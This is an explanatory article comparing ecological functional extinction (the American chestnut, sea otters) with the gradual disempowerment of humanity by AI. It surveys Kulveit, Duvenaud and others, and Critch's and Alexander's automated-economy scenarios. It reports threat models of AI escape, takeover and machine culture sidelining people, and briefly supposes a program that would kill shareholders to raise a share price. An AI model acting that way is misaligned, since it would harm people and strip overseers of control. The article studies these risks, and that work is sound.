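# Functional extinction of humanity: surviving as a species while losing our role in the systems we built

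## What functional extinction means, and how it differs from dying out

In ecology, functional extinction describes a population that is still alive, perhaps in large numbers, but no longer plays its former part in the system around it. The system behaves much as if the population were gone. Applied to people, the term describes a possible future in which humans live on, but machines do the work, make the decisions and produce the culture that economies and states now depend on people for. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually call this gradual disempowerment, meaning the slow loss of human influence over these systems as AI replaces people in them. The ecological term is still useful because ecologists have had to work out, in particular cases, under what conditions a living species makes no difference to the system around it.

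### The term in ecology

*The Ecology of Extinctions in Kelp Forest Communities* (Estes, Duggins and Rathbun, 1989) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Global extinction is the disappearance of a species everywhere, and local extinction is its disappearance from part of its natural range. Ecological extinction is a decline so steep that the species, although still there, "no longer interacts significantly with other species". The paper's possible example is the spiny lobster, which normally limits the numbers of the shellfish it eats. In one place where lobsters had become scarce or vanished, predatory whelks grew larger and more numerous, until they ate the lobsters instead of being eaten by them.

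The definition applies only to a species that had a role to begin with. Estes and colleagues point out that many species interact so little with their neighbours that losing them would change almost nothing.

"Functional extinction" is the name that stuck. *Extaille*, a short piece on the vocabulary of conservation, says that a researcher named Banks coined "extaille" for a species too scarce to matter ecologically, but hardly anyone adopted the word. People now use "functionally extinct" in at least three ways. Sometimes it means little more than that a species has disappeared from the record. In December 2006, for example, biologists declared the baiji, a Yangtze dolphin, functionally extinct after a six-week search found none. Ecologists who follow the 1989 definition mean that the surviving population no longer plays a significant part in the ecosystem. Others mean that the survivors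 can no longer sustain the population by breeding, as with the northern white rhinoceros, of which only two females remained by March 2018. *Defining the decline*, a glossary for research on falling insect numbers, gives only the breeding sense. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* reports a classification by Jarić that includes both the role and breeding senses, but lists very low abundance in place of disappearance from the record.

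These are different claims, and using the term "functionally extinct" without saying which one is meant can mislead people. In May 2019 the Australian Koala Foundation announced that koalas might be functionally extinct across Australia, and news agencies around the world repeated it. The Red List, the standard international register of threatened species, listed the koala only as "vulnerable".

Humans still appear in the record and can still breed as a species, so the sense of functional extinction that could apply to them is the loss of role. A species can lose its role while it is still common, so this could happen to eight billion people even though the 1989 definition ties the loss to scarcity. *Flying foxes cease to function as seed dispersers long before they become rare* (McConkey and Drake, 2006) describes fruit bats that carry large seeds away from the parent tree on Pacific islands.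 Above a certain density of bats, more bats meant more seeds travelling further than five metres. Below it, almost no seeds travelled that far, however many bats there were. The likely reason is that bats feeding in a crowd steal fruit from each other and fly off with it, whereas a bat alone in a tree eats where it sits and drops the seeds underneath.

Säterberg, Sellman and Ebenman, in *High frequency of functional extinctions in ecological networks* (Nature, 2013), used mathematical models of natural and theoretical food webs to study how often a species loses its function before it disappears. They raised one species' death rate until it or another species died out. If another species died out first, they counted the chosen species as functionally extinct, because it still existed but had become too scarce to support the rest of the web. This happened in up to 80% of cases. Large animals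 at the top of a food chain could bear only a small rise in deaths before becoming functionally extinct. Säterberg's thesis, *Functional Extinctions of Species in Ecological Networks*, adds that the species that died out often had no direct link to the one under pressure, and that functional extinction was more frequent in webs that mixed cooperation between species with predation than in webs of predation alone.

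The 80% figure is an upper estimate from models. The test behind it detects a species' loss of function only when another species goes extinct as a result. It would miss a species whose role another had taken over, as might happen to people.

### The American chestnut

The American chestnut (*Castanea dentata*) is probably the best-documented example of a species that survived but lost its ecological role. It once stood in the canopy over much of eastern North America. In parts of the Appalachians, about one tree in four was a chestnut, according to Enquist, Erwin and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience*. Its nuts fed wild animals and livestock. A fungus from Asia, first found in New York City in 1904, killed some four billion of the trees within about forty years.

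The fungus did not kill the species, because it does not attack roots in the soil. It enters through wounds in the bark and causes a canker that eventually kills everything above ground. The roots then send up new shoots from the base of the old trunk. In time the fungus infects those too, they die back, and the roots sprout again. This cycle can go on for decades.

*Consequences of Shifts in Abundance and Distribution of American Chestnut* (Dalgleish, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) estimates that 431 million American chestnut stems were alive, give or take 30 million, based on plots the US Forest Service surveyed between 2002 and 2012. That is about a tenth of the estimated 4.2 billion trees before the blight, so the species has not died out. But 360 million of the stems, or 84%, are less than 2.5 centimetres thick at breast height. The other 71 million are less than 2% of the old figure,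 and some of those may still be saplings. Nobody is sure whether the old estimate included seedlings. If it counted only canopy trees, a tenth overstates how much of the population remains.

The chestnut also grows across a larger area than it did before the blight, probably because people planted it outside its old range, in places such as Wisconsin. It has hundreds of millions of living stems, but Dalgleish and colleagues call it functionally extinct because it has gone from the canopy, a loss that a stem count or range map would not show.

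The chestnut is not much better off in the breeding sense. *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations* notes that its stems rarely flower and almost never produce viable seed before the blight returns. *Stochastic extinction*, an explainer on how populations die out by chance, describes adults that cannot produce a next generation as already on a one-way path to extinction, even when their numbers look reassuring. The chestnut may be on that path, but if so it is a long one, since the roots have kept the species alive for about a century after it lost its role in the forest.

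### Role, control and survival

A tree's part in a forest combines the shade it casts, the nuts it drops and the soil its leaves make. For people, role, control and survival can be separated. Here, a population's role is the work it does that a system needs in order to run. Control is the ability to change what a system does, whether or not one does any of its work. Survival means being alive. Role and control are easy to confuse because some work consists of making decisions. A judge who applies the law does work the courts need, which a machine might one day do. A parliament that can rewrite the law or close the court has control, even if none of its members ever hears a case.

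Familiar cases show that a population or a person can have one of these without the others.

| | Does the system need its work? | Can it change what the system does? | Is it alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired owner of a firm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dairy cattle | Yes | No | Yes |
| South China tiger, in zoos | No | No | Yes |
| Steller's sea cow | No | No | No |

The firm runs just as well without the retired owner, but she can still sell it or dismiss the manager. Dairy cattle are in the opposite position, since a dairy farm would stop at once without them, but they have no say in how it runs or how long they live. Nobody has seen a South China tiger in the wild for more than 25 years, and perhaps 100 live in captivity, where they depend entirely on what their keepers want. Steller's sea cow, a huge grazing mammal of the North Pacific, is the only one of Estes and colleagues' three cases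 that is extinct worldwide.

Functional extinction is strictly the loss in the first column. A humanity that had lost its role could be in the owner's position or the tiger's, and most of the disagreement is over whether the owner's position is stable or whether a population that nobody needs tends to end up in the tiger's and then the sea cow's. The usual precedent is working horses, whose numbers fell after engines took over their jobs. The owner is an imperfect model in one respect, because her control depends on the other people who staff courts, banks and police. If the whole species retired, machines would do that work too, and humans would be in charge only as long as the machines complied.

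Each of the three is a matter of degree, though the table shows only the extreme cases. People could lose their role in factories but keep it in nursing, or lose control of financial markets but keep control of a city council.

### Where the analogy fails

When a species drops out, the harm normally falls on its ecosystem. The sea otter is the classic case, though its local extinction was a more complete loss than functional extinction. By the start of the twentieth century, fur hunters had removed otters from most of their range around the North Pacific. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, the large seaweed that forms underwater forests. Without otters, the urchins multiplied and grazed the forests away. Estes and colleagues report that in the Aleutian Islands, the larger inshore fish were ten to a hundred times more common where kelp remained. The damage could also reverse quickly.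 Several hundred otters returned to Torch Bay in Alaska in 1986 and 1987, and by 1988 kelp dominated sites that urchins had stripped bare a decade earlier, and the researchers had trouble finding a live urchin.

If machines replaced people in the economy, it would keep running because the machines would be doing the work, and the harm would fall on people rather than on the rest of the system. A biologist looking for the usual signs of functional extinction, such as a collapse elsewhere in the system, might find none.

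Ecologists call species functionally equivalent, or redundant, when they do the same job and the system can lose one of them without much effect. The chestnut forest is a partial example. Oaks made up 41% of the trees that replaced the chestnut in the Great Smoky Mountains, and hemlock or tulip tree replaced it elsewhere. Enquist and colleagues write that a visitor today would hardly guess that anything had happened, since these forests look healthy and have much the same structure as others. Yet no single species seems to have taken over everything the chestnut did. Its leaves rot faster than an oak's and are more nutritious, so the soil has probably become poorer. How much else changed is unclear, because nobody measured the forest properly beforehand. Some changes may also be still to come, as *Floristic changes following the chestnut blight may be delayed for decades* notes that a community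 can take that long to respond to the loss of a species that shaped it. Redundancy can also delay the effects of a loss. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* describes species with similar roles as buffers that protect an ecosystem from an extinction at first, though not necessarily permanently.

Some ecologists doubt that species are ever fully equivalent. Michel Loreau, in *Does functional redundancy exist?* (2004), objected that tests of redundancy are hard to interpret, partly because species can overlap in one dimension of their way of life and differ in others. The same caution applies to people. A program that takes over an accountant's bookkeeping does not also replace her as a customer, taxpayer or juror, and whether anything needs to replace her in those roles is a separate question.

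The chestnut differs from the human case in one respect, though. The fungus removed the tree before oaks filled the gap, whereas humanity's replacement would itself do the removing. Patagonia offers a closer parallel. *Ecological extinction of native prey of a carnivore assemblage in Argentine Patagonia* (Novaro, Funes and Walker, 2000) found that native predators there ate mostly rabbits, red deer and livestock that people had brought in. The guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, and the lesser rhea, a large flightless bird, had become too scarce to matter as prey, quite possibly because the introduced animals competed with them for food. The guanaco was at low risk of dying out as a species, but the introduced animals had taken over its role as prey and filled it well enough to keep the predators fed.

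Nobody designed the Patagonian food web to benefit the guanaco, but people built economies and states, and mostly justify these systems by what they do for people. An economy that prospered while leaving people worse off would therefore fail by its builders' own standard. This is a value judgement, which cannot be derived from ecology.

### Among the definitions of catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore includes outcomes in which nobody dies. Bostrom sorts the outcomes into four classes. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into something more advanced. In a shriek, it does develop, but only into a narrow part of what would have been possible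 and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably drifts away from the things we value. Humanity's loss of its role and control to machines would be closest to a whimper if it happened slowly, or to a shriek if it happened quickly and made a bad result permanent.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom redrew the classes around technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has roughly all the productive power it could ever have. Humanity might die out before reaching it, stagnate short of it, reach it in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed, or reach it well and ruin things afterwards. A living but powerless humanity fits most naturally in the third class. But in both papers the outcome is a catastrophe because of the value lost, and powerlessness matters only so far as it leads to that loss. The definitions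 also refer to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. If people sat idle beside a machine civilisation full of good lives, the outcome might not be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though it would be if the machines had no experiences, leaving nobody to benefit from all that wealth.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One form is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible state. A small group might enforce such a world on everyone else, or most people might misguidedly want it. It might also be a world that almost nobody wants but nobody can change because of how the society works, which is the closest of the three to people losing control without anyone having planned it. Ord gives more weight to control than Bostrom does.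 He writes that an AI takeover need not kill anyone and could still easily be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently ceded control over the future, though he allows that the result might by luck be decent. A permanently powerless and miserable humanity is therefore an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, while a powerless but comfortable one is a borderline case.

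Permanence matters a great deal in both accounts, but functional extinction need not be permanent. Otters resumed their role in Torch Bay within about two years. Elsewhere people had to reintroduce them, with less success. Estes and colleagues estimate that about 150 of the 412 otters released in southeast Alaska remained a year later, and 4 of the 59 released in Washington State. Plant breeders have been trying to restore the chestnut for nearly a hundred years. If humanity lost its role but could take it back, the loss would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition, however unpleasant the interval. Whether humanity could take it back would depend mostly on how much control it had kept.

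Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), distinguishes several kinds of extinction without relying on the idea of potential. Humanity could go extinct because its numbers fall to zero, or because it evolves into another species. It could vanish forever, with or without successors, or vanish too soon, before it had finished something worth finishing. In another kind, normative extinction, *Homo sapiens* survives as a biological species but loses some attribute or capacity so important to being human that we would say humanity had gone. This category could most easily include a humanity that was safe, well fed and powerless, since it requires neither misery nor a wasted future. Whether it does depends on which capacity one thinks essential. Someone who thinks running our own affairs is essential to being human would consider people kept as zoos keep the South China tiger already extinct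 in this sense, while someone who thinks the essential thing is consciousness or love would not.

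## The view that societies serve people because they need them

People who had lost their role would be secure only if economies and states kept serving a population they no longer needed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should count on this. These systems, they argue, have served people only because they could not work without them. If so, people who lost their role would also lose the main reason they were treated well, and probably their control too.

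The paper, posted in January 2025, has six authors, including the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. In its scenario, AI improves in small steps while firms, ministries and individuals hand it tasks one at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost or quality. The scenario involves no seizure of power, whereas most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with deliberate misuse or with a machine that abruptly seizes power.

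### The six claims

The authors call a societal system aligned with people if it broadly rewards and produces what people want. Their argument runs as follows.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, and these are fairly well aligned with them. Nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labour and thought, which aligns them implicitly.
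3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest. Money buys influence over laws, for example, and the laws can then bring in more money.
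6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events. Eventually they may be unable even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the second claim. Someone who thinks that voting and spending are enough to keep societies aligned with people could accept that machines will take every job and still expect governments to behave much as they do now, provided people kept their votes and had some money. The authors think that explicit control is weaker than it looks, and that societies serve people in large part because they depend on them. Duvenaud made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in August 2025 and released the following January. He said that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and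 soldiers, and that he would be very afraid of a government of humans that did not need people, but not very afraid of a government of machines that still did.

Kulveit and colleagues say that the implicit kind of alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it absent. The explanation is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. Every ruler in history has needed somebody's work, so the evidence has to come from cases where rulers needed it less, such as states funded mainly by oil.

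Duvenaud also argues that life can only get so bad for people who are needed. As evidence, he says that even the worst governments on record never killed more than a small fraction of their own people. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, his own example of the worst, fits this argument poorly, because the regime needed its people to grow rice and perhaps a fifth of them or more died within four years. Being needed may well limit how badly a government treats its population, but that limit can still allow deaths on this scale.

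In the third claim, harm comes from losing something that used to hold a system back, while in the fourth, a fault that already exists gets worse. Duvenaud's example of such a fault is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its producers know it is poor, but anyone who makes something longer and more useful loses views. If each producer had a capable AI, they would make more effective clickbait, because the market would still reward it.

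The sixth claim holds only if the loss is permanent as well as large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence over civilisation's direction and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not by itself cause either. The paper therefore also has to show why people who saw the trouble coming could not reverse it, and most of its answer is in the fifth claim.

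### The economy

Most people live by selling their labour. Their wages pay for what they consume, so firms prosper by making things people want. Firms also need workers, which gives someone a reason to keep people healthy and train them. This arrangement depends on people being worth hiring.

Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks and left others that only people could do. A personal computer, for example, could not manage staff or design its own successor. The authors are concerned with AI that replaces human thought in general, so that a displaced worker finds a machine already doing the next job. Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, told Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, that if AI gets capable enough, nothing will remain that only humans can do. It is quite uncertain whether AI will become that capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual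 scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

Competition is the most familiar of three pressures that would drive the replacement. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer company whose owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so even an owner who cares about the workers must buy robots too or go out of business.

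AI can be copied, which adds to the pressure. It takes decades to raise and train one human expert. Once a company has trained an AI as good as the best rocket engineer, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle and put each on a different part of the rocket.

The third pressure is that people would stop investing in human skills. Duvenaud expects investors to ask why they should fund universities and training when they could expect a better return from machines. Students could reason the same way. This could begin before machines were better, since a degree pays off over forty years and people would have to guess what it would be worth over that time. Employers would then have another reason to prefer machines, because workers would be less well trained.

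*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants in everyday life, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. At first, then, people may lose their jobs to colleagues who delegate more to AI.

Economists' standard reply is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed, and that under the principle of comparative advantage two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. There should therefore always be something worth paying people to do, even in a machine economy. Duvenaud accepts this in part, but answers that it ignores the cost of dealing with people. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth three dollars to a company, but checking it, correcting the errors and making the machines wait costs four. The company would not take that person on even for free. Twelve-year-olds would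 work for very little, he notes, and nobody wants to hire them. For important work there would also be a moral objection, because once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless. Even where hiring people was profitable, the principle guarantees only some wage, which might not cover the cost of food.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Duvenaud described an economic version of each to 80,000 Hours. In the short run, he expects nearly all goods and services to become cheaper and better. People might live for a long time in luxury apartments while a machine economy grew around them. They would be richer than they are now but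 matter less and less to what the economy produced.

The second stage begins when the machine economy has doubled so many times that a basic resource, perhaps land or energy, runs short. Duvenaud imagines ten or a hundred people living contentedly on an acre. Others in the economy come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight and power could run millions of simulated minds. A tax on the acre could push the people out without anyone attacking them, just as property taxes already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need. If people's incomes double while the economy and the price of land grow a hundredfold, each person can buy twice as many manufactured goods but only a fiftieth as much land.

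### Culture

The argument about culture is the most original of the three and the least developed. Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. In this argument, ideas, customs and beliefs spread by copying, roughly as genes do, and some spread better than others. Until now they could survive only in human minds and in things that humans made and read. A belief that ruined its believers therefore tended to disappear, either along with them or when they joined a group with more workable beliefs. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become.

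Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The example is inexact, since the Cathars required celibacy only of their spiritual elite, and a crusade and an inquisition did much to destroy them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy of everyone, are a better example. They numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have dwindled to a handful.

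Duvenaud thinks three changes are weakening the limit. The first has little to do with AI. People are now rich enough to survive bad customs, and as the world comes to share one culture, fewer rival groups remain to do better, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. The second change would come when AI systems produce culture and pass it to one another. An idea could then spread widely without doing any human good, or even without any human believing it. The third is that people spend so much time talking to machines that AI has a large influence on what they hear and how it is presented. He observes that people used to fight over the wording of Wikipedia articles, and that ChatGPT's framing of a controversial subject now matters in the same way.

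One early case shows how attachment to AI can affect where resources go. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but backed down because so many users had formed close relationships with it. Duvenaud concedes that this unplanned outcome was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it, but he argues that people may themselves campaign for machines to have resources and rights.

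The researcher Tom Davidson objected, in a response to the paper, that people would still be the main customers for culture as long as they had money. AI might write all the novels, but they would be novels that people wanted to read. Duvenaud accepts that such a market could last, and the situation he describes is a good example of relative disempowerment. People would have plenty of books and films made to their taste, within a much larger culture that machines made mostly for each other. He fears that the larger culture could displace the human part whenever there was something to gain by it. For example, if people still held a veto or a vote that mattered, others could gain by spreading ideas that discouraged them from using it. Defending human interests might come to look bigoted and could in practice become illegal.

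The absolute form would be a culture that leads people to their own ruin. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies have already driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. Because those ideologies still relied on people, they collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but a culture carried by machines could survive without meeting them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that this is already happening, since recommendation algorithms on social media have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Its source for the claim about algorithms dates from 2014, before most of the period in question, so the claim needs better support.

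### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, to fight and to staff their offices. Kulveit told CBS News that states that stop needing their citizens are less likely to be democratic, and compared them to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian.

Duvenaud supports this with a story from the political scientist Allan Dafoe about how ordinary people gained their standing. In it, Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century because armies of trained musketeers were beating knights and badly armed peasants. The elite disliked the idea but had to compete. If competition forced rulers to invest in their people, Duvenaud argues, it could also force them to stop. The story is historically loose, because knights had left European battlefields long before then. A more accurate version would still leave open whether rights disappear when the original reason for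 them does. Duvenaud expects support for democracy to fade over time, along with people's ability to object. He does not expect Britain to cancel elections as soon as its workers become redundant.

His examples from Canada are smaller and more persuasive. He believes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, public health officials would have liked longer lockdowns, but the government needed people back at work. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick, fearing forest fires, banned people from walking in the woods, which mattered only to the walkers, but let industry continue there because the economy needed it. But both cases have other explanations. Voters were also tired of lockdowns, for example, so the government may have been responding to the ordinary, explicit control that people have through voting.

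The other half of the argument concerns force. Truckers who opposed a vaccine rule drove to Canada's capital in 2022 and blocked its streets for weeks. They could do this because they had trucks, and nobody will have one if trucks drive themselves. Armies are a more serious case. Someone who declares himself president on the radio has to persuade commanders and soldiers to go along, and anyone who knows a soldier can call and ask whether they have. If the army consisted of robots, a few people with administrator access could control it, and outsiders might have no way to tell who was in charge.

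The relative form of political disempowerment could be pleasant. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI advisers until they do little except pass the advice on. Voters may well feel better represented, at least for a time, but no candidate they elected could keep a promise to slow automation. For the absolute form, the paper describes a state that regards people as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed". Such a state would have no practical reason to grant people freedoms, and people would have no way to make it do so.

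### Why the systems would not correct one another

When one system fails people, they normally turn to another. If employers demand dangerous hours, voters can ask the government for a law, and if the government refuses, a newspaper or a church can shame it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work against AI, because each remedy uses people's power in one system to make up for power lost in another. If people were losing power in the economy, government and culture at the same time, they would have too little in any of them to make up for the losses in the others. Companies that profited from replacing workers would also have the motive and the money to influence laws and public opinion.

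Redistribution is their most useful example because it looks like the obvious solution. If AI had taken most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. That would solve the economic problem, at least for a while, because people could eat and firms would still have reason to make what people want.

The change, though, makes citizens depend on a government that used to depend on them for money. They cannot strike, because they have no jobs, and they cannot withhold taxes, because they owe none. The government can cut their payments or attach conditions to them, and the companies that supply its revenue now have the kind of leverage that workers used to have. People have their incomes back but have lost much of their bargaining power, and they will keep those incomes only as long as the government is willing to pay them.

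Duvenaud also argues that people whose whole income came from the state could get richer only by persuading it to give their group more. He expects them to become full-time activists, and compares them to baby birds cheeping for food that another bird will otherwise get. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people campaigned as effectively as protesters can today, the state could not cope and would restrict them. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, doubted that the pressure would be so strong, since people would still have wealth and every reason to defend their rights. Duvenaud acknowledges that the contest might not be purely zero-sum, because people could campaign together for a larger total.

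*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts that states serve people because they need them, and proposes passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to care. Early legislation might well be easier to pass. But the tax would secure only the money. A government that lived on it would no longer depend on its people for revenue, which is the danger the paper warns about, so something else, such as a strong constitution, would have to make it keep sharing the proceeds. Duvenaud himself cites Norway as a democracy that committed itself to sharing its oil wealth, at least in the short and medium term.

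Competition between states makes correction harder still. If one army lets AI make decisions in battle, its enemies come under pressure to do the same, because human commanders are slower. Duvenaud thinks that countries which gave their people a real say in government could fall behind in a similar way. How much this matters is disputed. At a workshop he helped organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable position while still spending heavily on welfare. The model covers only two powers, but it suggests that competition need not use up everything a state could spend on its people.

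### Why obedient machines would not be enough

Much AI safety research aims to build machines that do what their users or designers intend, but Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that methods for achieving this are not sufficient. The hammer maker's robots could follow instructions perfectly and the workers would still lose their jobs, because the owner has to replace them to stay in business.

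An obedient AI could warn its user that things were going wrong. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, and says that everyone who worries about the problem expects such advice to play a part in any good outcome. But he says it might fail because people can see a disaster coming and still be unable to agree on how to stop it, as happened before the First World War. He also expects the best systems to reach powerful people first, and those people to use them mostly for their own ends. He thinks things would probably go well if everyone instead received a very capable adviser on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity.

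The second reason is that governments and companies may not let ordinary people have AI that acts fully in their interests. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb, but it is less clear whether it should help organise a highly effective protest against the government. The government would have influence over that decision, and civilians might get restricted versions while the state kept the full one.

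So AI would strengthen the forces that push people aside, but it would also help people see those forces and work together against them. Duvenaud says it is not at all clear which effect would be stronger in the long run. His position is more modest than the paper's summary suggests, and probably easier to defend.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues offer four kinds of remedy:

- Measure how much influence people are losing, so that they notice in time.
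- Limit the influence that AI gains, for example by requiring humans to make certain decisions or by taxing the revenue AI produces.
- Strengthen human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that speak for ordinary people.
- Learn how to align whole societal systems with people, as well as single machines. This is a research programme more than a policy, and it has barely begun.

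They also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. By their own argument, the second remedy would be hard to keep up, because a firm or country that insisted on human decisions would lose ground to one that did not. Rules that every competitor followed would avoid this, and Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. He also finds this frightening, because a world government that got things wrong might be impossible to remove. He worries most about timing, because people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and by the time AI makes coordination easy, they may have too little influence left to shape the result.

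### How the authors have developed the case

A shorter version appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It makes the same argument, and its abstract describes the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible".

Kulveit has since told CBS News that people must avoid having to compete with machines at all, because they would probably lose. Krueger is much more alarmed. According to Woodhouse, Krueger expects the process to take about five years, puts the chance of human extinction above 50%, and thinks "we just need to stop".

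Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are still alive. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some of their influence slowly and then lose the rest fast, through a coup or a machine that escapes control. His estimate would drop to 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, whoever was competing. He is fairly sure that future beings will be able to see, remember and communicate, because those abilities help anyone who competes. He fears for things that don't help anyone compete, such as family farms and children's laughter.

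He has also begun looking for ways to test the argument. Turan, his co-author, runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and is working on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud and others are training language models only on text written before a given year, such as 1930, to see how well the models predict what happened next. If a method works on the past, they hope to use it to forecast the effects of current policies. He says he is an amateur in history and economics, and that he gave the interview partly to provoke historians and economists into doing the job better.

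David Duvenaud says that what would happen to people's property is one of the fuzzier parts of the story. If people own the machines, they should receive the profits and could live on them even if nobody needed their work. Duvenaud responds by pointing to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew far richer. English kings, who once held nearly all the power, became figureheads. He thinks an idle humanity that owned a machine economy it did not understand would be in a similar position, and might find that nobody respected its claims. But the aristocrats and kings kept their lives and, in many cases, a good deal of money, and Duvenaud admits that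 he has no decisive argument for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025) also discusses how property rights could erode.

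## The view that an economy without people ends in physical extinction

David Duvenaud leaves open whether people nobody needed could live on a small rent indefinitely. Other writers on AI doubt it and regard functional extinction as a stage on the way to physical extinction. They think an economy that no longer depended on people would eventually use up or spoil what people need to stay alive, even if nobody wanted them dead.

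### An economy that trades with itself

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the profit for some other purpose.

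Alexander then removes these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, a program runs the firm and an automated investment fund owns it. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change could make sense to a board that cared only about profit. If every firm made these changes, the economy would keep opening mines and building factories and would show all the usual signs of growth, but none of this activity would serve anyone.

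He is unsure how this could come about. In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can trade forever, whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots. But someone has to found these companies, and people have little reason to fund companies that serve only each other. The first companies sell to people, the next sell to those companies, and so on, so every firm's business should lead back to a human customer and every share to a human investor.

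Alexander therefore thinks such loops would form only by accident. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million because each was reacting to the other's price. Errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a consumer, and each slightly misjudged what the next one wanted, the mine might do something no consumer had any use for.

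Alexander worries more that automated firms would be hard to regulate. An automated ride-hailing service that ran on rented computers and took payment in cryptocurrency would have no office to raid, so a government trying to close it might have to arrest every driver and passenger. A program told to maximise a company's share price might even kill the shareholders, if automated funds would replace them as investors. Yet Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks a laboratory would probably produce a superintelligent machine before anyone had time to build a whole economy of automated firms.

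### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that competition could cause the loop to form without an accident, because it rewards speed. He first told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and he and Russell retell it with a short analysis in *TASRA* (2023).

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff for them, and a version for engineers can improve the software itself. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and goods become so cheap that average quality of life rises in almost every country. Firms that keep human workers on principle must either automate or close.

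An automated company can settle a deal as fast as the other side can reply, so it prefers to trade with other automated companies. In time, firms in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. This closed loop is the production web. It still sells cheap goods to everyone else, but it could carry on without those sales.

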